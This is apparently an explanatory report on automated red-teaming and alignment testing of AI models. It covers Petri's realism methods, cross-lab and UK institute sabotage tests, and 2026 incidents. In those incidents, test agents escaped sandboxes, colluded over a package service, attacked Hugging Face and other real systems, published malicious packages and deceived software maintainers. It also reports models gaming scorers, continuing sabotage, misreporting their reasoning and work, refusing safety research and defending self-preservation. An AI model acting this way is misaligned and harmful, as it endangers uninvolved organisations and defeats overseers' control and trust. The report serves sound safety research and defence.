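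| Target | Realism win rate in coding tests, without and with Dish | Realism win rate across 149 seeds, without and with critique refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9%, 21% | 10%, 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1%, 2% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2%, 3% | 2%, 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.1%, 3% | 1%, 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1%, 3% | 14%, 23% |

Dish's gains are statistically significant only for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, because the experiment used just 24 coding seeds. When models compared Dish tests directly with ordinary Petri tests, they chose the Dish version as more realistic 62% to 82% of the time. But the Dish tests still looked much less realistic than real conversations, and the targets voiced suspicion about as often as before. Using both methods together gave the best result for every model in the coding tests, including 9% for GPT-5.5.

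Critique refinement reduced how often models said they suspected a test, to almost never on some models. But the win rates in the table show that this isn't enough, because a model can stop mentioning a test and still be able to pick it out if asked.

Realism also costs money. To compare the methods at a similar cost, Ahlqvist and colleagues gave the ordinary tester 235 turns instead of 30 and let it try several approaches. On all three models compared, the worst of these attempts showed more concerning behaviour than critique refinement found. Part of that lead may come from choosing the highest of several scores, which is more likely to be a false alarm by the judge. On Sonnet 4.6 the lead nearly disappeared (0.36 against 0.35) when the researchers excluded attempts that had strayed from the seed. They conclude that longer tests are a better use of money for an operator who wants to find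 as much misbehaviour as possible, and that realism matters more to one who fears that a model is behaving well only because it recognises the test.

Critique refinement has two other drawbacks. Realistic conversations tend to drift from the seed's goal, especially with GPT-5.5. Its advice to the tester mentioned that goal in only 9% of cases, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. The gains in realism remained on the seeds where the tests kept to the goal. The method also lets a model help design its own test, so a model could cheat by giving bad advice. The researchers saw no sign of this and expect that testers could still detect it in current models.

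### Worse behaviour or better

Evidence is mixed on whether models behave worse when they don't suspect a test. In Anthropic's January experiment, most models misbehaved about as often after the tests became more realistic. In the September experiment, critique refinement raised the scores for concerning behaviour on Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but lowered them on GPT-5.5. Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar, who built a similar tool called Gram for Google's Gemini agents, found that more realistic settings and fewer nudges to misbehave reduced measured sabotage to almost zero.

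These results conflict less than they seem to, because making a test more realistic also changes the situation it presents. Ahlqvist and colleagues found that critique refinement made the tests longer, subtler and more gradual. Sonnet 4.6 refused the openly harmful requests common in ordinary Petri tests but was more likely to go along when the harm was part of routine work. Opus 4.8 more often reported doing things it hadn't done, and long tasks gave it more opportunities for such false reports.

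GPT-5.5's worst behaviour in ordinary tests was taking drastic action that nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator. It did this when it had proof of wrongdoing, a blunt order to stand down and nobody to turn to. The realistic tests never recreated those conditions, which may be why its score fell, whether or not it was less suspicious that it was being tested. Gram's result has a similar problem, since removing the nudges alone could have reduced sabotage.

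Petri's scoring rules could also account for some of the increase on the other three models. Once a target indicates that it knows its actions aren't real, the judge is supposed to score its later actions no higher than 4 out of 10 for concerning behaviour. A method that stops the target from voicing suspicion removes that limit, so the score can rise even if the behaviour stays the same. However, the researchers also found new kinds of misbehaviour when they read the Claude transcripts.

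A developer therefore can't correct a clean result by adding a standard allowance for evaluation awareness, because the true failure rate may be higher than the measured rate for some models and lower for others. Running the same seeds with and without the realism methods, and reading transcripts from both, would at least show whether those methods raise or lower a particular model's measured failure rate.

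### The transfer to Meridian Labs

When Anthropic released Petri 3.0, it also handed control of the tool's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that already maintained Inspect, the testing software Petri runs on, and another tool called Scout. Anthropic said it wanted to keep Petri "independent of any AI lab" so that people inside and outside the industry would see its results as neutral and credible. It compared the move to its earlier donation to the Linux Foundation of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to other software.

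Meridian Labs' independence depends partly on who pays for its work and who can overrule it. Neither Anthropic's announcement nor the introduction to Petri's documentation names its funders or board members. Meridian Labs describes Petri as a collaboration with the red team of the UK's AI Security Institute, based on Anthropic's original work. Petri's first-named author, Kai Fronsdal, is affiliated with both the Institute and Meridian Labs.

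Anthropic still supports research on Petri. It supplied most of the computing for the September paper on realism, and one of the paper's two senior authors works there. The other support came mainly from Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker, and from a research group it funds. Research that improves Petri may continue to depend on a company whose models Petri tests. Anthropic's involvement doesn't make the paper's findings wrong, though, and some of them are unflattering to its models.

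Since the transfer, Meridian Labs has maintained Petri's code, default seeds and scoring rules, which makes it harder for Anthropic to change the defaults in favour of its own models. But anyone who runs Petri can replace those defaults, and Anthropic still runs it when testing a new Claude model. Anthropic chooses the seeds, the tester, the judge and the number of runs, and decides which results to publish.

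Anthropic has used Petri in this way on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. In the earlier blind test, where a researcher had to identify saboteurs, Anthropic used an internal version with about 700 seeds, roughly four times as many as the public set. Running the public version on a Claude model therefore doesn't necessarily repeat Anthropic's test. Testing is independent when someone other than the developer chooses what to look for and publishes the findings, as the UK institute can when it uses Petri on models it didn't build.

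### Open tools and closed tools

Unlike OpenAI's GPT-Red, Petri is open, which reduces the setup cost for these outside operators. A university group or a small government team can start with the existing seeds and scoring rules and spend its money on runs and review. Outsiders can also adapt the tool to questions its developers didn't cover. *A multi agent extension for petri*, for example, modifies it to test several target models in the same conversation.

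Publishing Petri is also less risky than publishing GPT-Red would be, because Petri contains only instructions for models that people can already use, not a model trained to attack other models. Petri can still produce harmful material, and Meridian Labs warns that companies may block accounts that send too many harmful requests. Such blocks mainly affect outside testers, since a developer can exempt its own.

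Outsiders may also be unable to write the opening words of the target's reply, a technique that worked well in AuditBench. Many companies now restrict it for their customers, so Petri leaves it off by default.

The main weakness of an open tool is that developers can prepare for it. A developer could train a model on Petri's public seeds until it passed them all, much as GPT-5.6 learned to resist GPT-Red's attacks. Developers could also train on Petri's seeds and transcripts by accident, if these end up in the internet text used for later models. Those models might then recognise a Petri test more easily, or behave well only in the situations it covers.

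An operator can avoid much of this by using the open tool with its own seeds and keeping them private until after the release. It would then have to pay people to think of the scenarios, which is the part of the work that Petri automates least well.

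## Tests run by a rival company and by a government institute

Before Anthropic published Petri, it used the same kind of automated tester on OpenAI's models, with OpenAI's agreement. OpenAI tested Anthropic's models in return, and the two companies published their findings on 27 August 2025. OpenAI described this as the first major exchange of its kind between AI developers.

### The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic

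OpenAI and Anthropic each tested models that the other had already released, through the other's developer API. Each also relaxed some external safety filters that would have blocked the tests. OpenAI could read Claude's reasoning, but Anthropic could not read the private reasoning of OpenAI's models and had to leave out any test that depended on it.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise. Anthropic tested the general-purpose models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 for comparison. A version of Opus 4 trained to help without the usual refusals ran the tests from 250 seed instructions. Opus 4 also judged the results, without being told which model it was scoring. The misuse scores are averages over about 1,250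 conversations, each 32 or 80 turns long.

Overall, o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help with harmful requests, such as planning a terrorist attack or making illegal drugs, and a direct request was usually enough. Every model except o3 was sometimes sycophantic, agreeing with users or praising them too much. Some models urged a user with apparent delusions to seek help, then encouraged the delusions after a few turns. However, o3 was the most likely to refuse harmless requests. It did so in about 4% of transcripts, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4.

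Anthropic also ran its investigator agent, which chooses its own line of inquiry, 50 times on each of the six models. Each run took about half an hour. In these tests o3 resisted misuse no better than the Claude models, so its ranking depended on which of Anthropic's two methods was used.

In its report on the other half, OpenAI (2025) concentrated on different problems. Claude models were best at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks. In tests of whether models make up facts, Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often but gave more false answers. o3 and Sonnet 4 did best on tests of scheming, in which a model secretly works against its instructions.

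### Lessons and later tests

In listing what it had learned, neither company named a serious failure that its own tests had missed. OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's results on reasoning models matched its own, and that it was already working on most of the weaknesses Anthropic found. The tests that were newest to OpenAI used unusual scenarios, including whistleblowing and conversations about spirituality. Anthropic wrote that it had learned about limitations in its own models, but described them only as research challenges in alignment, robustness and instruction following.

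Anthropic also found problems with its own testing software, which made the models write tool requests as plain text in a format designed for Claude. GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with tools in about 6% of transcripts, almost certainly because of this format. Bowman and colleagues published no scores for deception or self-preservation, partly because the tester often failed to set up those complicated scenarios properly and the judge often lost track of the effects of the target's actions.

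The tests turned up few surprises, but this is weak evidence against such exchanges because customers had already been using the models for some time. The timing also makes it hard to tell whether the results led to improvements. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after the tests ended and reported that it was less sycophantic and better at resisting misuse, but most of the work on that model was probably complete when the tests ended.

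All six models now have successors, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. Anthropic expected joint exercises to remain a small part of its testing because they take a lot of organising, and it preferred to publish its tools for others to use. Six weeks later it released Petri and said that the public seed instructions could roughly reproduce its half of the exchange. It has since used Petri on newer OpenAI models, including GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. These tests repeat part of the exchange, but without the joint arrangements that let the companies relax filters and correct misunderstandings before publication.

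### A rival's expertise and interests

A rival developer knows how these models fail, has plenty of computing power and can run tests with a model that lacks the usual refusals, which few other outsiders can get. It also has a commercial reason both to look hard for faults and to exaggerate them. The 2025 results do not look self-serving, since each company reported areas in which the other's models beat its own. Each was about to publish findings on the other, which probably encouraged fairness but may also have encouraged politeness. A company testing a rival without being tested in return would have less reason to be fair or polite.

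The design of a test can distort a comparison even when both companies are honest. OpenAI's test of conflicting instructions replayed conversations that human red-teamers had developed to beat OpenAI's own models. Claude may have done well partly because nobody had searched for its weak points. Anthropic designed its blackmail scenarios around Claude's known faults, which could have favoured OpenAI's models in the same way, but the plain-text tool format put those models at a disadvantage. Automated scoring also caused problems in one jailbreak test, where Claude models matched o3 only after OpenAI accounted for the judge's mistakes.

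Two developers can also miss the same harms. Bowman and colleagues argue that no single team can think of every useful test, and the companies did test for different things. But both built their tests around harms that AI developers already worry about. If neither had thought of a harm that depends on local knowledge, exchanging tests would not have revealed it.

A company also has obvious reasons not to give a rival its unreleased models, so the rival is likely to find faults only after customers have been exposed to them. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) can sometimes test models before release.

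### The UK institute's tests for research sabotage

The institute used a pre-release version of Petri in its 2025 tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the *System Card* (2025) for that model, Anthropic thanks outside testers for sharing results "often with a very rapid turnaround", which suggests the testers had little time.

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, describe a fuller set of tests on Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. Each target played a research assistant at an AI company. It had to help change or monitor an AI model's behaviour and had opportunities to do the work badly on purpose. The researchers varied the aim and method of the research, whether the research affected the target itself or a different model, and whether a simulated person was present.

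To make the tests convincing, Souly and colleagues studied the requests that Claude Code sends to its model and rebuilt its tools. They then checked whether models could tell simulated sessions from real ones by the institute's staff. On ordinary work, the most successful model identified the simulated session 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The sabotage scenarios were easier to recognise as simulated, often because so much was at stake in them. Souly and colleagues think some of this is unavoidable, because companies probably don't yet use AI for many of the high-stakes tasks that most need testing.

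The institute found no sabotage. The judge flagged some transcripts, but every flagged transcript that people reviewed was a false alarm, usually because the target had reasonably justified doing less than its best work. The cost per distinct confirmed failure can't be calculated here because there were no confirmed failures to divide by. The institute still paid for the runs and the review, which produced evidence that sabotage is uncommon in such situations. A developer may value that evidence, but the cost per failure doesn't measure that value.

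The tests did show that Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research. They sometimes argued that a model's efforts to preserve itself could be legitimate, or that an AI system should not help train itself without human approval. The institute's staff saw the same behaviour in their own work when Sonnet 4.5 declined to format some text for the study because the research involved deception. A developer that relies on Claude for safety research would want to know about these refusals, and testers who only counted sabotage would have missed them.

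The researchers could read the full reasoning of the Anthropic models but not that of GPT-5, which limited what they could conclude. In 26.5% of cases without extended reasoning and 36.3% with it, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test. GPT-5 never mentioned this, but it also wrote less, and the researchers would not have seen any mention in its reasoning.

The institute's independence was also limited technically, because it used Sonnet 4.5 as the tester throughout, including in the tests of Sonnet 4.5 itself and of its successor, Opus 4.5. Souly and colleagues chose Sonnet 4.5 because it worked best in early trials, but a Claude tester may miss some of the same things as a Claude target.

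### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7

By April 2026 the institute had expanded the tests to 297 scenarios, in which the model being tested completed a whole research task without human help. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reports results for pre-release versions of Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, with two earlier models for comparison. Again, none of the four models started sabotaging research on its own. If the 297 scenarios count as independent runs, this suggests a sabotage rate below about 1% in similar situations.

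A new test measured whether models would continue sabotage that had already begun. Another model produced the start of a task, including reasoning and actions meant to undermine the research, and the target model took over partway through. The target could report and correct the problem or continue the sabotage.

| Model | Share of inputs in which it actively continued the sabotage |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7% |
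| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% |

Mythos Preview was also more likely to misrepresent its reasoning in its output. This happened in 65% of cases where the earlier history included reasoning about sabotage and the model carried on with the sabotage, compared with 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The institute does not know why. An operator without access to the model's reasoning could not have measured this difference.

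The test is artificial because it supplies the bad intention that testers did not find in the other scenarios. But a similar situation could arise in practice, since one AI agent may inherit unfinished work from another. The results may also hint at how a model would behave in untested situations, though the institute says the relationship is unclear.

All the models could reliably distinguish the test scenarios from real use when asked to, so good behaviour in the tests is weaker evidence than it looks. The test environment can also reveal that a model is being tested. According to UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*, in another exercise that month an AI agent running in an isolated environment on the institute's research platform worked out the institute's name. Knowing that it is working for a testing institute gives a model good reason to suspect a test.

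The institute's account of the Mythos and Opus 4.7 tests omits the time allowed for testing and Anthropic's response. The two models almost never refused to help with safety research, a clear improvement on the models tested in 2025. Anthropic may have acted on the institute's earlier findings, but the improvement alone doesn't prove it.

### GPT-6 Astra's unrequested attacks

UK AISI's report of 28 September 2026 on supply-chain attacks by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was much less favourable. These attacks tamper with software that other people rely on. According to the institute, Astra carried out unsanctioned activity of this kind in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models did.

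The tests were simulated, so no real software was at risk. In UK AISI's July runs, by contrast, agents had live internet access and took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. A higher rate in simulation does not show how often a customer's copy of Astra would carry out a real attack.

OpenAI's own tests indicated the opposite. The company states that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, previously its leading cybersecurity model, and better at staying within its authorised scope. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that, according to OpenAI's launch announcement, Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%.

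Both sets of results could be accurate. A model can behave better in most situations and worse in one that the developer's tests don't cover, just as some models with planted faults misbehaved only with certain users. OpenAI may also have trained Astra on situations resembling its own tests, in which case those tests would overstate the improvement elsewhere. A customer who saw only OpenAI's 0% would have been misled about Astra's behaviour. This is a better argument for an outside operator than anything in the 2025 exchange, because the institute measured behaviour that OpenAI claimed to have improved and found that one form of it had become more common.

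OpenAI published some of the unfavourable evidence itself, in Astra's system card (its account of the model's safety tests). Socket, a software security company, reports that the card describes independent evaluations in which the model attempted simulated supply-chain attacks and created fake identities. The launch announcement left these findings out. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, 25 days before the institute published its report.

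### What a government institute can and cannot do

The institute doesn't sell AI models or depend on fees from the developers it tests. It works with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre on how defenders can use advanced AI, which gives it expertise that few private evaluators can match. Companies may also trust a government body with material they would not share more widely, as Gray Swan did with its full collection of successful attacks. The institute has also tested the internal systems that AI companies use to monitor their own models.

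It also publishes tools that can reduce other operators' costs. One of them, optstop, keeps testing where results are uncertain and stops where the estimate is precise enough. This could save money on runs, but people would still have to check the failures the judge flagged.

The institute's main weakness is that developers decide whether to cooperate. It describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "voluntary collaborations", and it has no power to demand a model or block a release. A developer embarrassed by a report could give the institute less time or access for the next test. The institute still published bad news in the Astra report, but outsiders cannot tell whether this risk has influenced what it chooses to test.

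The US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. In April 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to test models together and share access to them. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes a joint test they published that November. In December they published another, of OpenAI's o1.

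They worked together again in July 2026 to test Kimi K3, an open model from China's Moonshot AI, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models in hacking ability. Governments don't need a developer's permission to test an open model, because anyone can download it. But they usually get it when everyone else does, too late to prevent the release.

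## Accidents during automated testing in 2026 and the safeguards they call for

Most of the testing accidents that became known in the summer of 2026 happened in tests of hacking ability, not in red-teaming for unsafe answers. They are relevant to red-teaming because in both kinds of test the operator gives a capable agent a hostile goal and the tools to pursue it, often with the usual safeguards switched off. When such an agent reaches something outside the test, it harms people who never agreed to take part.

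### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks that each require a model to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. The main model tested was an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never intended to release. For the test, OpenAI had turned off the filters that its products use to block dangerous hacking requests, because it wanted to measure the models' full ability.

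Agents based on this model, and a few based on GPT-5.6 Sol, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of the company's servers, downloaded four private collections of source code and gained administrator-level control of a group of machines. They also attacked OpenAI and took control of part of its research infrastructure. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

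OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated computer with no direct route to the internet. But the agents shared a service that supplied software packages, and they turned it into a message board. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, worked with another group, Redwood Research, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

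The incident began with impossible tasks. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat. Within hours they could produce the expected answer to any task, but they believed that the automated scorer would also check how they had found it. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI's technical report gives more weight to the explanation that they were looking for solutions. The attack gained them nothing in either case, because the scorer did not check how they had found their answers.

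Some agents recognised that the attack was out of bounds and refused to join. Others had doubts but dropped them. OpenAI reports that one agent reasoned that it should not harm real infrastructure, but carried on when another agent, which had no authority over it, posted the word "GO".

### Missed warnings

OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission, but the leaders who later handled the security response did not know how serious the agent's behavior was. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to an ExploitGym test. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

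On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the shared service. OpenAI took it offline the next day, found that agents had gained administrator control of it and fixed the weaknesses it knew about. Testing resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet within about a day, and they began breaking into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before anyone had connected it with OpenAI. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, 22 days after the June alert, OpenAI had another alert, this time about an attack on its internal systems. Agents were still gaining access to those systems almost five hours later. OpenAI began stopping the tests that day, and on 20 July it found the link to the Hugging Face intrusion and told Hugging Face.

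This account of the warnings comes from OpenAI alone, because METR's investigation did not cover OpenAI's response or planned repairs. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could remove confidential material from the published findings. METR also acknowledges that it was aware it might discourage companies from inviting investigators.

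The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although the same model had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Their main findings are still much better evidence than OpenAI's account alone. The Decoder reports that METR wants outsiders in future investigations to be able to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data.

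### Anthropic's tests with a contractor

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own hacking tests for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs. In six of them, Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. All six involved a test environment run by the contractor Irregular. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open.

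In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company that happened to share its name with a real website. It broke into the real company's systems, reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data, and continued after recognising that the system was real. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public library of Python packages. The software ran on 15 systems in about an hour and gave the model a security company's credentials. In the sixth run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

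Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed any of this, although the earliest incidents dated from April. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed either. METR is now investigating these incidents too, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It later put more of the blame on the models. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* quotes the company as citing poor operational security along with "motivated reasoning" and a "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task".

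Anthropic has also acknowledged that its pre-release audits, the kind of work it uses Petri for, gave no warning of misalignment this severe. Automated red-teaming therefore missed a serious fault that emerged by accident in a different kind of test. Anthropic has since added tests aimed directly at the behaviour, including a broken hacking task with no permitted solution.

### The UK institute's 122 runs

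The UK institute left the internet connection open on purpose so that agents could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35. These rates are a poor guide to other situations because most of the actions were part of one agent's sustained effort, and the runs were not independent, since later agents reused accounts and instructions that it had left behind.

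In the most serious case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented people to vouch for the code and sent deceptive messages to the project's maintainers. A maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm. The software developer Willison (2026) reproduces a 34.5-hour timeline of the episode.

The institute's security team noticed the behaviour on 28 July, three days after it began, because data was leaving a test system through a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff ended every run within about an hour. Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no hacking filters had attacked real targets. The institute accepts part of this criticism. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and did not reconsider soon enough as models improved.

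### Accidents by operator

Two developers, a contractor and a public body all had accidents, so having an outside organization run a test does not by itself make the test safe.

| Operator | Internet access | Start | Noticed by the operator | How it noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Blocked, but agents got past the controls | 11 July (Hugging Face's servers) | 19 July | Security alert about its own systems |
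| Anthropic and Irregular | Open by mistake | April (earliest case) | 23–24 July | Review of old transcripts |
| UK institute | Open on purpose | 25 July | 28 July | Security alert about outgoing data |

The institute was the quickest to notice and contain the problem, but it had only 122 runs to deal with, while OpenAI had tens of thousands of agents. Anthropic found six harmful runs in 141,006 (0.004%), and the institute found ten in 122 (8%). These rates don't show which was more careful, because Anthropic searched a wide range of past tests, while the institute counted repeated attempts at one challenge.

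Using an outside operator can create a mismatch between the test instructions and the machines. Anthropic wrote its instructions on the assumption that there was no internet connection, but Irregular supplied machines that had one. When two organisations share a test, one of them must be clearly responsible for checking that the instructions match the machines. Anthropic has announced new rules for third-party testers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*.

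### Isolation, targets and permissions

Verified isolation would have prevented Anthropic's incidents. Before a campaign starts, the operator should try to reach the internet from inside the test and confirm that every attempt fails. This check has to include every service an agent can use, because OpenAI had tested its sandbox and the agents still found unknown flaws in the shared service. OpenAI's repairs in early July closed only the routes it had discovered, so an operator should repeat the whole check after each repair.

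OpenAI now requires its riskier research to run in sandboxes with two independent layers of network controls. It is also developing tools that use its models to look for ways out of the sandboxes, which is automated red-teaming of the test environment. The UK institute is adding finer network controls to its hacking tests, and its staff will have to justify any internet access.

Because isolation can fail, targets should be simulated or belong to someone who has agreed to the test. A quick search might have revealed that the fictional company in Anthropic's test shared its name with a real one. Test designers can also use web addresses ending in ".test", which internet standards reserve so that nobody can register them. In the UK case, the agent seems to have mistaken an unrelated software project for part of its task, so a list of permitted targets would have helped.

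Instructions are an easy way to set such limits. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if its instructions had explained which systems it could attack. The UK institute had not told its agents to avoid deceiving people, and it accepts in its technical report that clearer instructions might have prevented the behaviour, according to *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026). But ExploitGym's agents were instructed to use only the specified flaw, and about 700 of them still attacked another company.

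Narrow permissions limit what an agent can do when it ignores its instructions. An agent that needs to download tools does not need permission to send email, open accounts or publish code. In early July, OpenAI removed its agents' shared credential for the package service, but the agents then rebuilt the message board using only the access they needed to install packages. Operators therefore have to restrict what a service allows as well as who can log in to it. OpenAI eventually cut the package service off from the test environment.

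The operator can also make cheating less likely by checking that each task has a permitted solution. In some of the UK runs, faulty instructions led agents to conclude that there was none. The institute is adding such checks, and OpenAI is training models to stop or report the problem when a task is broken. Neither measure will prevent all misbehaviour, because some of the institute's agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions needed to solve the task properly.

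### Monitoring and limits on runs

OpenAI's monitoring tool sent an alert on 27 June, but the people who received it let the test continue. Live monitoring needs someone who knows enough to recognise an escape and has the authority to end the run. OpenAI also had software that checks models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not use it on these tests.

OpenAI now requires this monitoring software whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or testing. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the software detecting worrying activity. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Anthropic is expanding its own monitoring, and the UK institute is introducing a system that can block unauthorised actions as they happen.

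OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be optimistic, because the company improved its monitoring of these behaviours with hindsight. A pause could also come too late, because the new targets allow up to an hour between detection and a pause. On 11 July, agents took only 26 minutes to go from first leaking data from a Hugging Face server to sharing live credentials with one another. OpenAI is working on automatic shutdown for when nobody responds.

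Limits on time and spending would also help. The more reasoning OpenAI allowed its agents, the more likely they were to join the message board. A 12-hour limit would have forced someone to look at the UK institute's agent early in its campaign. Testers might lose few useful findings, since larger budgets added little in *Discovery or Memorization?*. But a developer that wants to know the most a model can do has good reason to allow long runs. It might instead require a person to read the transcript and approve each extension. OpenAI's plan of action includes tools for stopping tests quickly but no fixed limit on their length or cost.

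### Logs and attack material

Anthropic could discover the April incidents in July only because it had kept the transcripts. The records that OpenAI gave METR did not include the time of each action, and most were missing small parts of the agent's activity.

In about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, agents made one command look like another. All the cases METR found were small experiments. OpenAI says no attempt it observed affected the logs its scorers and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless those logs are separate from the transcripts METR read. Either way, an operator should record commands and network traffic from outside the sandbox, where an agent cannot edit the record.

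Attack tools left behind by one agent can help the next. On 19 July, agents based on a different OpenAI model found keys and code from the earlier activity and used them to regain administrator control. The later agents in the UK tests similarly used the accounts and instructions they found. Operators therefore need to keep collections of working attacks, including those produced by red-teaming tools such as GPT-Red, away from other agents as well as criminals.

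The same applies to the models that can create such attacks. OpenAI shut down the research model and moved its saved versions to restricted storage. During its own incident, the UK institute cut off internal access to its most capable models.

### Reports to victims and authorities

A private report lets an affected organisation change its passwords and look for damage before the news is public. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the day it found the connection. Anthropic identified its three incidents on Friday 24 July and notified the organisations on Monday, except one that it still hadn't reached when it published its findings on Thursday. The UK institute told GitHub, the site where its agent had been active, before publishing. All three did better than Dreadnode, which published harmful replies from Meta's model without warning Meta.

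A rule that sets a deadline for telling the authorities would have to specify when the period begins. If it began when OpenAI found evidence of harm to another company, the start date would have been 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. The start date would have been 5 July if the period began when OpenAI discovered that agents had taken over one of its internal systems. A three-day deadline would then have expired three days before the agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, and an official might have asked why the tests had resumed.

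Neither rule would have revealed Anthropic's incidents sooner, because the company did not know about them. Operators also need to review transcripts regularly, not only after an accident at another company.

### Cost and delay

According to Forlini (2026), OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August. OpenAI also held back a significant number of training and testing jobs for its next model, Astra, until it could move them to more secure systems. The company acknowledges "significant cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no amount.

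Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July. According to Reuters, it paused external tests of unreleased models for "several weeks" and its internal ones more briefly, and said on 31 August that external testing had resumed. It also paused some training (Axios, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). About 150 product engineers moved to work on security, reliability and privacy, but Gizmodo reports that this began in early April, so the accidents do not fully explain the move.

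METR's $400,000 in free model access is the clearest published figure for the cost of any part of the response. That is about $300 for each of the 1,300 transcripts, compared with $25 for 15 minutes of a reviewer's time in the invented example at the start. The comparison is rough because METR's transcripts were extremely long and the credits also paid for experiments. But the figure excludes salaries, and it shows how expensive review can become when agents run for days and work together.

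Protecting an ordinary campaign should cost much less. Suppose the operator of the $25,000 automated campaign in the invented example spends another $10,000 on isolation, $1,000 on automated monitoring and $2,400 on a person to watch the tests for 24 hours. Each of the campaign's 20 distinct confirmed failures would then cost $1,920 instead of $1,250, slightly less than the human team's $2,000. On the next checkpoint, with the isolation already in place, the cost per failure would fall to $920 if the campaign found another 20. These safeguards therefore favour operators that test often, as other setup costs do.

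### Isolation and realism

Isolation makes some tests less realistic. A criminal using a model can look things up online, so a test without internet access may underestimate what the model could help that person do. The lack of a connection may also show the model that it is being tested. Anthropic has called for a wider discussion of how to weigh the realism of internet access against its risks.

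In Anthropic's accidents, models did harm because they mistook the real world for a test, which is the opposite of evaluation awareness. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing its malicious software on the real internet would be wrong, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the year in its environment was 2026. Making simulations more realistic does not solve this problem and could worsen it, because a model that often encounters convincing fake companies has more reason to think a real one is fake.

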